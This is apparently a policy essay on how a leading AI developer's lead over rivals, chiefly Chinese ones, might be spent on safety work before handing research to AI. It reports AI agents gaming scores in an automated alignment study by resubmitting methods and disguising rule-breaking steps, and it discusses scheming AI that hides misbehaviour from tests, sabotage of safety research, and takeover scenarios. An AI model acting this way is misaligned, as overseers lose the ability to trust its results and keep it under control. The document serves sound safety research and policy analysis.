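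Dependence therefore delays a follower in overtaking the leader more than in catching up. That delay is valuable if the leader has stopped to avoid building something more dangerous, but it helps much less if existing systems would be dangerous in careless hands.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whose group wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the United States would also slow China (interview summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He therefore wants the American government to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

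The same reasoning suggests that the leader should advance as fast as the follower could without the leader's help. If that is 40% of the leader's full speed, the leader can keep its place indefinitely while taking two and a half years to make a year's worth of progress. While security is poor, the additional progress from going faster would leak to the follower anyway, so the leader loses almost nothing by giving it up early. The leader can hold this slower speed until its systems are capable enough to do much of the safety research, and only then use its lead to stop advancing completely.

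All the developers in the leading country would have to slow down together, or the next company would take the lead and become the source of leaks. During the 2026 crackdown, for example, Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta when Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs harder to distil, according to one of Reuters's sources.

It would also be hard to set the right speed. Nobody can observe how fast Chinese developers would advance unaided, because their releases combine their own work with whatever they have taken from others. If the leader estimated the follower's unaided speed at 40% and it was actually 60%, the leader would lose about 2.4 months of its lead each year while believing the lead was steady.

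Better security changes the best time to slow down. If nothing leaked, a year at full speed would add 7.2 months of progress to the leader's lead, and a follower moving at 40% of that speed would need 18 months to make up that difference. Slowing down early would then give up a lead the leader could have used later. But waiting would also bring the leader to the more dangerous systems sooner.

### Locking the doors

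Preventing theft of the model weights matters most, because a leader could lose its whole lead in a day if they were stolen. A 2024 study by the think tank RAND described 38 ways to steal weights and five levels of security. The first level stops amateurs, the second stops opportunistic attacks by professional hackers, and the third stops criminal syndicates and malicious insiders. The fourth can withstand ordinary operations by the most capable states, and the fifth can withstand their highest-priority ones.

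A company that wants to keep its lead over China needs at least the fourth security level, and probably the fifth once its models matter to the balance of power. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections for its most capable model in May 2025, it did not claim to have reached either level. It aimed to stop most criminal groups and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. RAND thought security against the most capable states would take much more investment over several years, so a leader cannot wait until it decides to pause before starting this work.

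Developers can also keep a model in-house or release it only to a few trusted customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Followers can't distil a model they can't query, so a two-month delay in public access denies them up to two months of its outputs. The delay also costs the developer sales, and Lambert expects no leading company to stop offering its models to other businesses for long.

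Strong defences on one model may just divert extraction attempts to another. According to Infobae, Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to extract cyber capabilities from Fable, found its defences harder to break, and switched to the older Opus 4.6. The defences still partly succeeded, because Zhipu had to learn from a weaker model.

Anthropic tries to catch distillation of its commercial models by looking for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow skill. It has also tightened identity checks and shares what it finds with other developers and cloud companies. The delays at Zhipu and Moonshot suggest that such measures had begun to work by November, but Moonshot's reported switch to Google and Meta means that one weakly defended American model can undo much of the benefit.

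Lambert believes that stopping distillation completely is close to impossible and that restricting chips would achieve far more. In a later Interconnects essay, *The distillation panic*, he warned against hasty laws on distillation, since researchers everywhere use the technique for legitimate work and could easily be made to look like criminals.

### Chip controls and the 12-to-24-month lead

The American government has done more to restrict access to chips than to restrict distillation. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for foreign data centres that rent Chinese companies advanced computing power above a threshold roughly equivalent to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Providers that were already doing this without a licence have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

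Moonshot is especially exposed because it prefers to rent computing power abroad. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that the usual six months between its major releases could stretch to a year or more if it lost all foreign access, and that Chinese data centres could not make up the shortfall. The source expected its next flagship to slip to about mid-2027. Longer gaps would not necessarily slow its progress by half, since each release might improve more. None of this affects an American company's lead over other American companies, which can buy the same chips.

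Months before the rule, Anthropic claimed in its *2028* paper that the United States and its allies might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. They would have to stop chip smuggling, restrict the use of foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and curb distillation. China would then not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the paper's other scenario, governments do not take these steps, and Chinese models stay a few months behind or catch up.

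The paper gives no calculation for its range, but we can check it roughly using a rule drawn from the Institute for Progress's estimates, that each doubling of computing power adds 3.25 months of lead. Anthropic cites a study in which stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, enough for a lead of about 11 months. A 12-month lead would require a ratio of 13 to 1, and a 24-month lead would require nearly 170 to 1.

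The lower end of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible if the leaks stop. The upper end requires a further advantage, which Anthropic expects to come from recursive self-improvement. That forecast may prove right, but Anthropic would gain commercially if its Chinese rivals fell behind.

Amodei had made a similar case in January 2025, after the release of R1. He argued that well-enforced export controls would decide whether China could obtain the millions of chips needed for AI smarter than almost all humans, which he expected in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get the chips, the United States and its allies might be the only ones with such systems for a while, and might use them to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He feared that if both sides had equally good AI, China might pull ahead militarily by devoting more of its talent and money to military applications.

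The political scientist Jeffrey Ding criticizes both documents in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He notes that the decisive date moved from 2026–27 in the first to 2028 in the second, and complains that people in AI policy have been telling him since 2017 that human-level AI is two years away. His research on electricity and other general-purpose technologies found that they took decades to transform armies and economies. He also doubts that China would put equally good AI to use faster than the United States, since the share of Chinese businesses that use cloud computing is half the US share.

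If Ding is right that AI will take ten years or more to affect national power, an extra year's lead in 2028 is worth less, and the long-term drawbacks of export controls, including a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs American suppliers, matter more. But a leader that spends its lead on safety is worried about what a new model might do soon after it is built, perhaps inside the developer's own data centre. That harm could happen before armies and businesses adopt the technology. Ding allows that AI which improves itself might break the historical pattern, but he gives the possibility little weight.

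### Slower now, more independent later

Anthropic denies that the controls created China's drive for self-sufficiency. Beijing launched its large chip-industry programmes years before the controls, and Chinese manufacturers still lack the most advanced chipmaking machines. According to the analysis Anthropic cites, Huawei's share of computing power output relative to Nvidia's will halve to 2% in 2027. The paper also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who said American chips had a huge effect on China's AI development and dismissed the worry that importing them would slow self-sufficiency.

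This shows that China would have tried to build its own chips anyway, but the controls may still affect how hard Chinese companies try and which chips they choose. Developers that can rent Nvidia chips have little reason to rebuild their software for Huawei's, and the November rule gives them a reason to do so. According to The Business Times, Moonshot planned to approach Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, although it was also looking for chips to rent in Europe. Zhipu and DeepSeek were already working with Huawei.

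A shortage of chips can also push developers to do more with what they have. In late November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters (a measure of a model's size). The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models three or four times as large. Anthropic argues that such discoveries themselves take computing power. The American lead would disappear only if Chinese developers kept finding improvements that American ones missed.

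Chan told VOA that he thinks the gap between American and Chinese models will widen in the near term, but that switching to Chinese hardware could make China's AI industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Paul Triolo, a consultant who also spoke to VOA, calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain the long training runs that leading models need. Chan would judge this by how well models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform.

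Chip controls slow a follower's independent progress at first, so they suit a leader that expects to use its lead within two or three years. A leader that saves its lead for the 2030s may face followers that no longer depend on American chips or models, and so would not slow down when the leader did.

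## What lead time is spent on, and when

A leader that slows down has to decide how to use the time and how capable its systems should be when it stops. The most detailed published plan for a company with a short lead is to stop late, once AI systems can do most of the safety research. Each month then produces more research, but the company first has to build and use systems that are more dangerous. The plan also relies on AI doing safety research that people can check, and the experiments of 2026 support that only for problems where results can be scored clearly.

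### The work of a pause

A pause begins with testing for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for signs of goals the developer did not intend. Testers most need to rule out scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. A scheming AI may behave well whenever it suspects a test, so a clean result is, by itself, only weak evidence that an AI is not scheming.

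When the tests find misbehaviour, engineers can retrain the system. But penalising the behaviour may only teach the system to hide it, so it is safer to study the failure first, for example by training small models to misbehave in a similar way and seeing which fixes work on them. Meanwhile, other staff can strengthen the company's security, and the company can use its AI systems for safety research.

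Extra months help most when experiments must be run one after another. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude test ways of retraining small models, and each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip. In three months, a team could do about 4,300 such runs one after another. They warn, however, that harder failures may appear only when an AI works on a task for days. If each round of training and testing took five days, three months would allow 18 rounds. More chips would let the team try more fixes in each round, but would not add rounds.

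Checking the results takes time too. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that a safety claim should stay provisional until other teams have tried to reproduce it and to break it. If each check takes a month, a three-month pause has room for at most three results that build on one another, even before counting the time needed to produce them.

Security against the most capable states takes years to build, so a few months add little to it. Researchers also can't observe faults that would appear only in a more capable system than the one they have, however long they wait.

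### The alignment roadmap

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040. The project also published an alignment roadmap for a world with no agreement to slow down and, as one of its authors notes in the comments on *AI 2040*, much less lead time. Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote the roadmap to advise a responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead. They assume that the company's leaders will make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, but are still inclined to continue development. They call the roadmap a very rough draft.

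The strategy has four phases. The first, preparation, has already begun and lasts until AI either triples the productivity of people doing AI research or can do nearly all of a fairly senior research engineer's job. Until then, AI systems are too weak to threaten humanity directly or speed up safety research much.

In the next phase, mitigation, the company keeps building more capable systems while trying to stop them from causing a disaster and to get useful safety work out of them. Greenblatt and Larsen worry most that a scheming AI will plant hidden flaws in its successors, since AI will by then be designing much of the successors' training. They also worry that it will sabotage the safety research. The company uses some of its AI labour to gain more time, for example by designing ways to verify international agreements or by demonstrating dangers that might persuade a government to act.

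The third phase is the pause, which by default starts at a capability level that Greenblatt and Larsen call Min-H, for "minimum handoff". This is the lowest level of general ability at which AI could take over both AI research and the continuing safety work, provided it was also aligned well enough and the company had improved a few of the AI's narrow skills. A system can therefore reach Min-H without being safe to put in charge. Larsen tentatively estimates, with 80% confidence, that AI at this level would speed up AI research by 5 to 100 times.

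The company spends the pause finding out whether it can trust these systems and fixing what it can. The pause ends with the handoff, when people leave the development and safety of further AI systems to AI. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Greenblatt and Julian Stastny describe a handoff in which AI does virtually all the work of building its successors, deals with outside threats and makes the strategic decisions. They hope the first systems in charge won't need to be perfectly aligned, because those systems would work on improving their own alignment and wisdom.

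The company should keep some of its lead in reserve for after the handoff, because the AI systems it hands off to will need time to build their successors safely. If AI did safety research six times as fast as people, a two-month reserve would add a year's worth of research at human speed. Greenblatt and Larsen don't set a size for the reserve. Signs of scheming would be a reason for a longer pause, and a fast-approaching rival would be a reason for a shorter one.

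After the handoff, in the fourth phase, the AI systems have to keep rivals from building something misaligned. If safe methods need little extra time or resources, the systems can share them and rivals will probably adopt them. If the methods need a lot, rivals in a hurry won't use them, and the company's AI would have to stay ahead, help bring in regulation, or sabotage the rivals' projects. The roadmap's most extreme example of sabotage is the company taking over the world.

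Greenblatt and Larsen write that, with so little time, the most likely outcome of this plan is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI. They also expect real companies to do worse. A company might race past the stopping point while insisting on keeping people in charge, and end up handing over control without deciding to, because its staff could no longer follow what the AI was doing.

### Three months early or three months late

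A month of lead is worth more near the stopping point because AI does more of the research by then. In one of his estimates, Greenblatt calculates the speed-up for safety research by raising the speed-up for AI research to the power of 0.6. The exponent is below one because safety work is harder to check. When AI research goes 3 times as fast, safety research goes about twice as fast (3^0.6 ≈ 1.9). At 20 times, the formula gives a safety speed-up of about 6 (20^0.6 ≈ 6.0), though Greenblatt expects the actual speed-up to be somewhat lower than this at such speeds.

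The example below uses those two speed-ups, but its risk figures are invented. Suppose a company has three months to spend. Without a pause, it would face a 10% risk of catastrophe before reaching the stopping point and a 50% risk from the handoff. The handoff risk halves each time the company completes as much safety research as people could do in six months without AI. An early pause also cuts the first risk from 10% to 4%, but leaves no time for another pause before the handoff.

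If *p* is the risk on the way to the handoff and *q* is the risk from the handoff itself, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

| When the company pauses (invented risks) | Safety research done | Risk on the way | Risk from the handoff | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, with research 2 times as fast | 6 months' worth | 4% | 25% | 28% |
| Late, with research 6 times as fast | 18 months' worth | 10% | 6.25% | 15.6% |
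| Late, but research only 2 times as fast | 6 months' worth | 10% | 25% | 32.5% |

The late pause is much safer if AI makes safety research six times as fast. It stops being safer if the risk on the way to the pause is above 23% instead of 10%, or if the speed-up is below about 2.6. Larsen's lowest figure for the stopping point is AI research going 5 times as fast, which gives a safety research speed-up of 2.6 by Greenblatt's rule. With these risks, waiting until that point might gain the company nothing.

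The example also assumes that no theft or rival's breakthrough wipes out the lead before the company has spent any of it.

### Reasons to stop sooner or later

Greenblatt and Larsen would consider stopping before Min-H if the company could not keep its AI under control until then. With a short lead, though, they would probably accept some risk of losing control before Min-H to have more time to prepare the handoff. A company with a long lead can avoid this choice by pausing once on the way and again at Min-H. Stopping early also makes sense if security is so poor that rivals would quickly copy any further progress.

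A company might instead go past Min-H if its AI is too weak to finish the research and people can still keep up with a stronger one. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt this will happen often, because they expect human understanding to be the limit by then, so a smarter AI would have to wait while researchers checked its earlier work. The company might also need stronger AI for a different strategy, such as emulating human brains so that people could work at the speed of AI. If a company's leaders refuse to stop, its safety team may have to wait for more capable AI before it can prepare even a basic handoff.

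In a 2025 plan for a fictional developer called Magma, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer also favoured stopping late. He advised Magma to advance quickly until AI was meaningfully speeding up its own research. Until then, Magma would spend most of its safety resources on preparation, which meant warning others about the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and building very strong security. After that, it could aim either to replace its human researchers with AI it could trust or to secure a coordinated pause. If neither was possible, it could give up its own frontier development. Clymer has also argued that researchers should concentrate on safely replacing themselves, and leave the problem of making superintelligence safe to the AI that replaces them.

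### The case for an early handoff

Greenblatt and Stastny think a company planning to defer to AI should do so when its systems are only slightly more capable than they need to be for that. Close supervision is slow, though the company's leaders may feel safer building stronger systems and supervising them that way.

Suppose a reckless rival is three months from AI that can improve itself rapidly, and that people would need 25 to 125 years of research to work out how to respond. To finish in time, AI would have to do this work 100 to 500 times as fast as people. That may be possible for systems that think 50 times as fast as a person and work in far greater numbers. But if people had to understand each result before the AI could build on it, the speed-up might be closer to 10 times.

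Handing control to a weaker system early removes this delay and leaves more of the lead for the work that follows. A weaker system is probably also less able to deceive its testers. If a company puts off the handoff, its AI may not be able to finish the work in the time left. The company would then have to spend more of its lead building a stronger AI, which would leave even less time.

This argument only works if AI is about as good as human experts at research that nobody can easily check. In the comments on *AI 2040*, one of its authors agrees that making AI this competent at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default. The agreement in *AI 2040* would allow many years to work on the problem with AI of roughly human ability, but a company with a lead of a few months would not have that time. An early handoff that goes wrong also removes any chance that the rival will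 stumble or that governments will step in during the remaining months.

*Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. Once people have handed over trust, they can no longer stop the AI if it turns against them. In one ending of *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo's group, the two handoffs happen months apart. From about September 2027 the AI systems are on course to take over, but they keep obeying orders for several months, so company heads and politicians still believe they are in charge.

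Kokotajlo would ideally avoid both handoffs, or make both at once with high assurance. He also considers having AI systems watch one another, so that people could hand over decisions but never trust. In the comments on *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a co-author of the Redwood essay replied that handing over trust may well be right even when there is a serious chance that the AI is scheming, if the alternatives are worse.

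### Letting rivals pass

A company can also stop for good and let its rivals overtake it, which Carlsmith would call dropping out. Greenblatt and Larsen include this option in the roadmap as "self immolation". The company would put all its staff and computing power into safety and offer the results to whichever developer eventually made the handoff. Giving up first place would also show governments and competitors that it took the danger seriously.

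The main objection is that a developer in a hurry might ignore these methods or use them badly. Greenblatt and Larsen think this is plausible, but say companies should be wary of an argument that suits their interests so well. They doubt that any chief executive would agree to let a competitor overtake them, but think it quite plausible that people will later see agreeing as the obviously moral choice.

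The company would also lose access to the most capable systems unless the new leader shared them, so its researchers might soon be working on problems that no longer mattered much. It would have no say in how anyone used the next model, though it could study its own last model for as long as it wanted.

### How much of the research AI can do

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an April 2026 experiment in which a weak AI model supervised the training of a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the stronger model did no better than the weaker one, and 1 means it reached its full ability. Two researchers scored 0.23 after seven days of work. Nine copies of Claude then reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the results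 disappeared in production.

Chen and colleagues published a broader test in August. They had teams of five Claude agents work on ten known faults, one at a time, including deception and agreeing with whatever the user believes. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on small models. For every fault, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents knew nothing about.

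Twenty-eight safety researchers also proposed methods and had up to eight hours for each idea. On the seven faults the researchers covered, the agents beat the best human idea after about six hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

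One part of the study came closer to the roadmap's requirement that each generation of AI align a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is two points higher on Epoch's index, or less than two months ahead at the recent rate of progress. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The score covers only the same ten faults, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training.

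The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often they resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but some tried to disguise a step that broke the rules. The researchers caught these attempts and excluded them from the results, but noted that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Larger teams may need closer watching. In another study, summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, groups of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

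Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* says that automation becomes more important for helping safety research keep up as AI begins to build itself. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may still improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure. Their agents had a score to improve, but no such score exists for undiscovered faults.

There is no established way to decide whether a new AI is safe enough to take over safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI could produce convincing but badly wrong safety research even if it is not scheming. Training an AI to win people's approval removes only the mistakes they notice. An AI may also make errors that no person would, which reviewers won't think to look for.

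Copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots. Suppose the copies run ten studies, each with a 50% chance of missing that an AI is scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 1,000. But suppose they all rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all ten would miss the scheming if it is false. The chance that all ten miss it then rises to about 1 in 10. A company that treated the studies as independent would be far too confident in their results.

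The need for human judgement limits what a late pause can achieve. If people must do a share *h* of the safety work at their own speed, even infinitely fast AI can't speed up the whole by a factor of more than 1/*h*. The late pause in the earlier example needed a speed-up of at least 2.6 to beat the early one, which is possible only if people's share is below about 38%.

Nobody has measured that share. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI agents the records of completed research projects too recent to be in their training data, and testing how well they continue the work. A leader could start this testing before it stops, without using up any of its lead.

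## Estimates of how much lead is needed

Published estimates of how much lead a developer needs range from a few months to more than ten years. These are informed judgements, since nobody has measured how much a month of safety work lowers the risk from an advanced AI, and the people who give figures often warn that they are rough. The estimates also depend on the goal. Someone who wants to halve a large risk may settle for a year or less, while someone who wants the risk to be very small asks for many years. In late 2026, the American lead over China met only the shortest estimates.

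### Greenblatt's five plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts the possibilities into five plans by how much political will each needs. Plans with more support allow more time.

| Plan | Time for safety work | Where the time comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A | About 10 years | Strong international cooperation |
| B | 1 to 3 years | The US government secures a lead |
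| C | 2 to 9 months | A leading company spends its own lead |
| D | Little or none | A small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power |
| E | None | Almost nobody is working on the problem |

He put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Even so, he concluded that people worried about this risk should work mainly on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

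Greenblatt later helped write *AI 2040*, which labels similar plans with the same letters. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports that Greenblatt put the takeover risk at about 20% for its Plan C and 45% for its Plan D, a race in which developers spend at least 1% of their resources on safety. Greenblatt and four co-authors each estimated the risk under the Plan A of *AI 2040*, and their figures ranged from 19% to 30%. His earlier 7% for Plan A looks optimistic by comparison, but the two Plan As differ in their details, so he may not have changed his mind.

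Earlier in 2025, he guessed, with very low confidence, that a well-run one-year pause at a fairly competent company would cut the risk to around 20%, from around 40% with a token effort. By a one-year pause he meant giving up a year's worth of progress. The company could stop for twelve months, or it could put half of its researchers and computing power into safety for two years, around the time AI becomes able to do all AI research.

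Greenblatt thinks a year could achieve this much because people would need only one AI fit for the handoff. Researchers would try fixes on models that misbehave in realistic ways. If the tests gave a good indication of whether a fix had worked, he thinks researchers would probably need no more than 32 tries, even if they picked at random from the promising methods. At five days each, 32 tries in a row would take a little over five months. A company with enough chips could run many of them at once.

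The tests are the weak point, because a fix may pass them by only hiding the misbehaviour. More tries would make this problem worse, since each one is another chance to find such a fix.

### Calls for years

A company that hands its work over to trustworthy AI still needs time afterwards. In 2024 Greenblatt wrote that once such systems arrived, he would want more than three years before competition forced anyone to build much more capable ones. He thought much of the danger came from AI far beyond human ability, so he wanted trustworthy systems of roughly human ability to have time to prepare for it. A leader that had to take both this time and his one-year pause from its own lead would need to be more than four years ahead.

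The ten-year slowdown in *AI 2040* includes a similar delay. AI matches the best human experts in 2035, and governments hold it at that level for five years while researchers learn to align it. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen describes spreading development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, has asked for less time. He wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. Models in 2026 can do both, so researchers now have real faults to study.

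Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. If this is the kind of capability he calls critical, an extra year or two would postpone it from 2027 to between March 2028 and September 2029. He presents the extra time as very helpful, not as the minimum needed. He also wants developers to slow down together so that none has to give up its position to get that time.

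In November 2026, Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks of AI "very small". *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a reply for the AI Futures Project, argues that getting the risk that low would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long". Lifland does not believe that researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with help from AI systems. He therefore thinks that making the risks very small probably requires an international agreement.

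In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi also rejects Amodei's claim, arguing that careful engineering and moderate caution will not be enough. thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, so the two disagree about whether the same approach will work on much more capable ones.

Some people suspect that alignment is hard enough to require a pause of 10 to 30 years. They think the difficult part is judging whether an experiment really shows that an AI is trustworthy. That takes careful reasoning about questions that nobody has framed properly yet, and a company may not notice when it gets the answer wrong. Help from AI might shorten the pause to between 3 and 10 years.

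Greenblatt gave about a 5% chance that alignment is this hard. He added that even at 50% he would still concentrate on getting a pause of about a year, because a 20-year pause is so much harder to get. As a rough illustration, if a 20-year pause would cut the risk from 40% to 5% and a one-year pause would cut it to 20%, the long pause reduces the risk by 35 percentage points and the short one by 20. Campaigning for the long pause is then better only if that campaign is at least 57% as likely to succeed as one for the short pause. If there is a 50% chance that the short pause would achieve nothing, its expected reduction falls to 10 points and the threshold to 29%. Someone who thinks a 20-year pause is a tenth as likely to be achieved as a one-year pause would choose the short one in either case.

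### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's first scenario, describes in detail a short slowdown that works. In October 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain has an AI system that outperforms its human researchers, and its safety team has found signs that the system is working against them. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the company carries on and people lose control of AI, and one in which the company slows down.

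In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain restricts the suspect system, catches it lying and shuts it down. The company goes back to an older model and brings in outside experts, which makes its alignment team five times as large. They train a new series of systems that must reason in plain English so that people can read the reasoning. These systems reach superintelligence in April 2028, compared with late 2027 in the other ending, a delay of roughly five months. The resulting superintelligence does what its overseers want.

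OpenBrain has only a two-month lead, but it can delay for five months because the American government makes its domestic competitors give up most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, so it can catch up after the delay. Without this help, a company with the same lead would have had to resume after two months or fall behind.

The ending also depends on some fortunate technical results. The evidence against the AI appears before it is too late to act, the older model is safe enough to use, and the new training method works within months. If reading the systems' thoughts had shown that they were still scheming, the company would have had no time to develop another method. The scenario acknowledges that this ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment.

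They were harsher about the same strategy in 2026. Plan C in *AI 2040* begins with a pause by the leading American company and then refers readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. According to Hamamoto, *AI 2040* calls the plan "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan", because a few months would leave the safety teams too small, too rushed and too optimistic about their own work. Larsen and Kokotajlo gave it about a 70% chance of ending in an AI takeover, and Greenblatt gave it about 20%. The other three authors' estimates fell in between.

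### Why the estimates differ

The main estimates are below, from shortest to longest.

| Source | Date | Time | Level of safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, Plan C | October 2025 | 2 to 9 months | About 20% takeover risk, on his 2026 estimate | A willing company can prepare a hasty handoff |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | April 2025 | About 5 months | Success in the story; 20% to 70% takeover risk for the similar Plan C of *AI 2040* | Readable reasoning and extra computing power |
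| Greenblatt, one-year pause | 2025 | 1 year | Risk falls from 40% to 20% | Realistic test models allow trial and error |
| Amodei | September 2026 | 1 to 2 years | Risk "greatly" reduced | Today's models have faults worth studying |
| Greenblatt, Plan B | October 2025 | 1 to 3 years | Safer than Plan C | The government gives safety teams time to focus |
| Greenblatt, after AI can take over safety work | 2024 | Over 3 years | Trustworthy AI has time to prepare | The most capable systems pose much of the danger |
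| Lifland | December 2026 | Many years | "Very small" risk | Alignment is far from solved, even with AI's help |
| Greenblatt, Plan A | October 2025 | About 10 years | 7% takeover risk | Countries cooperate to develop AI slowly |
| *AI 2040* | July 2026 | 10 years | 19% to 30% takeover risk | Half the time goes on aligning expert-level AI |
| Advocates of a very long pause | 2025 | 10 to 30 years | Justified confidence in alignment | The problem needs slow conceptual work |

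Most of the spread comes from three things: how hard alignment is, how much AI speeds up safety work, and how much risk people will accept. A simple model shows how much each one matters. Let *W* be the years of research, at human speed, that it takes to halve the risk, and let *s* be the number of times faster that research goes with AI's help. Cutting the risk from *r*₀ to *r* then takes

(*W* / *s*) × log₂(*r*₀ / *r*) years.

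Greenblatt's guess that a one-year pause would halve the risk means *W*/*s* is 1. It might be 0.5 if AI helped twice as much as he expected, or 3 if alignment were three times as hard. The next table starts from his 40% risk and gives the length of pause needed in each case.

| Risk accepted | Half a year per halving | 1 year per halving | 3 years per halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 months | 1 year | 3 years |
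| 10% | 1 year | 2 years | 6 years |
| 5% | 1.5 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| 1% | 2.7 years | 5.3 years | 16 years |

These pauses run from six months to 16 years, which covers most of the range of published estimates. The model probably understates how hard it is to reach low risk, since researchers will fix the easiest problems first and later halvings of the risk may take longer. There may also be faults that no amount of research on current systems would reveal.

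The starting risk matters too, and it could explain much of the gap between Amodei and his critics. Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders put the risk from misalignment at about a fifth of his own estimate. If so, they would start from 8% rather than 40%. If the risk halved each year, a pause of one or two years would reduce 8% to 4% or 2%, which Amodei might reasonably describe as a great reduction. The same pause would reduce 40% to 20% or 10%.

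People who know the same evidence can also disagree widely about how hard alignment is. The *AI 2040* team worked together for about a year and was judging a plan it had written itself, yet its members' estimates of takeover risk under Plan C ranged from 20% to 70%. They also disagreed about the race, with Hamamoto reporting that Kokotajlo put the takeover risk under Plan D at 90%, twice Greenblatt's figure. The estimates for each plan rest on slightly different assumptions, but they suggest that Greenblatt thinks slowing down for a few months would remove more than half the risk, while Kokotajlo thinks it would remove less than a quarter.

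Greenblatt expects AI to make safety research several times faster by the time a company pauses, whereas Lifland describes companies' plans for achieving this as "nebulous" and still expects the research to take many years. If the true speed-up were 2 instead of 6, every pause in the model would have to be three times as long. A leader that had planned on a speed-up of 6 would complete only a third of its safety work in the time it had allowed.

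Longer slowdowns also usually come with more people and money for safety, which complicates estimates of how much lead is needed. Hamamoto gives Lifland's median estimates for each plan in *AI 2040*, if the United States tried it starting in early 2029. The length of a slowdown here is the time between AI that can automate programming and AI able to take over.

| Plan in *AI 2040* | Time between the two stages | Takeover risk |
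|---|---|---|
| D: race | About 1 year | 75% |
| C: leading company spends part of its lead | About 1.1 years | 60% |
| C+: domestic regulation as well | About 1.5 years | 55% |
| B: sabotage of China's AI projects | About 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| A: verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 28% |

Lifland said he was "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, though he was confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. Going from Plan D to Plan C adds only about five weeks but lowers his estimate of the risk by 15 points, while going from C+ to B adds at least six months and lowers it by 5. The extra five weeks can't account for all of the 15-point drop. A company that is willing to slow down at all will probably also run more tests, put more staff on safety and act on what they find.

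Plan A takes only six times as long as Plan D, but Lifland expects it to provide a million researcher-years of safety work instead of 200, and 200,000 times as much computing power for safety. A leader that had six years but not the extra researchers should not expect the same result. A company with a short lead could still lower its risk by moving more of its staff and chips to safety before it had to stop.

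### Comparing need with supply

The estimates in the table measure delay, so they can be compared with the leads that analysts measured in late 2026. OpenAI led its nearest rival by 1.7 months in September, but this is a high estimate of the lead available to a company acting alone, since Anthropic had caught up by late October. The American lead over China was between four and nine months, and the government could use all of it only by slowing every American developer at once. Dividing each lead by the time needed gives the share of that time the lead would cover.

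| Estimate | Months needed | Covered by a 1.7-month company lead | Covered by a 4-to-9-month US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's Plan C | 2 to 9 | 19% to 85% | 44% to all of it |
| Amodei's extra year or two | 12 to 24 | 7% to 14% | 17% to 75% |
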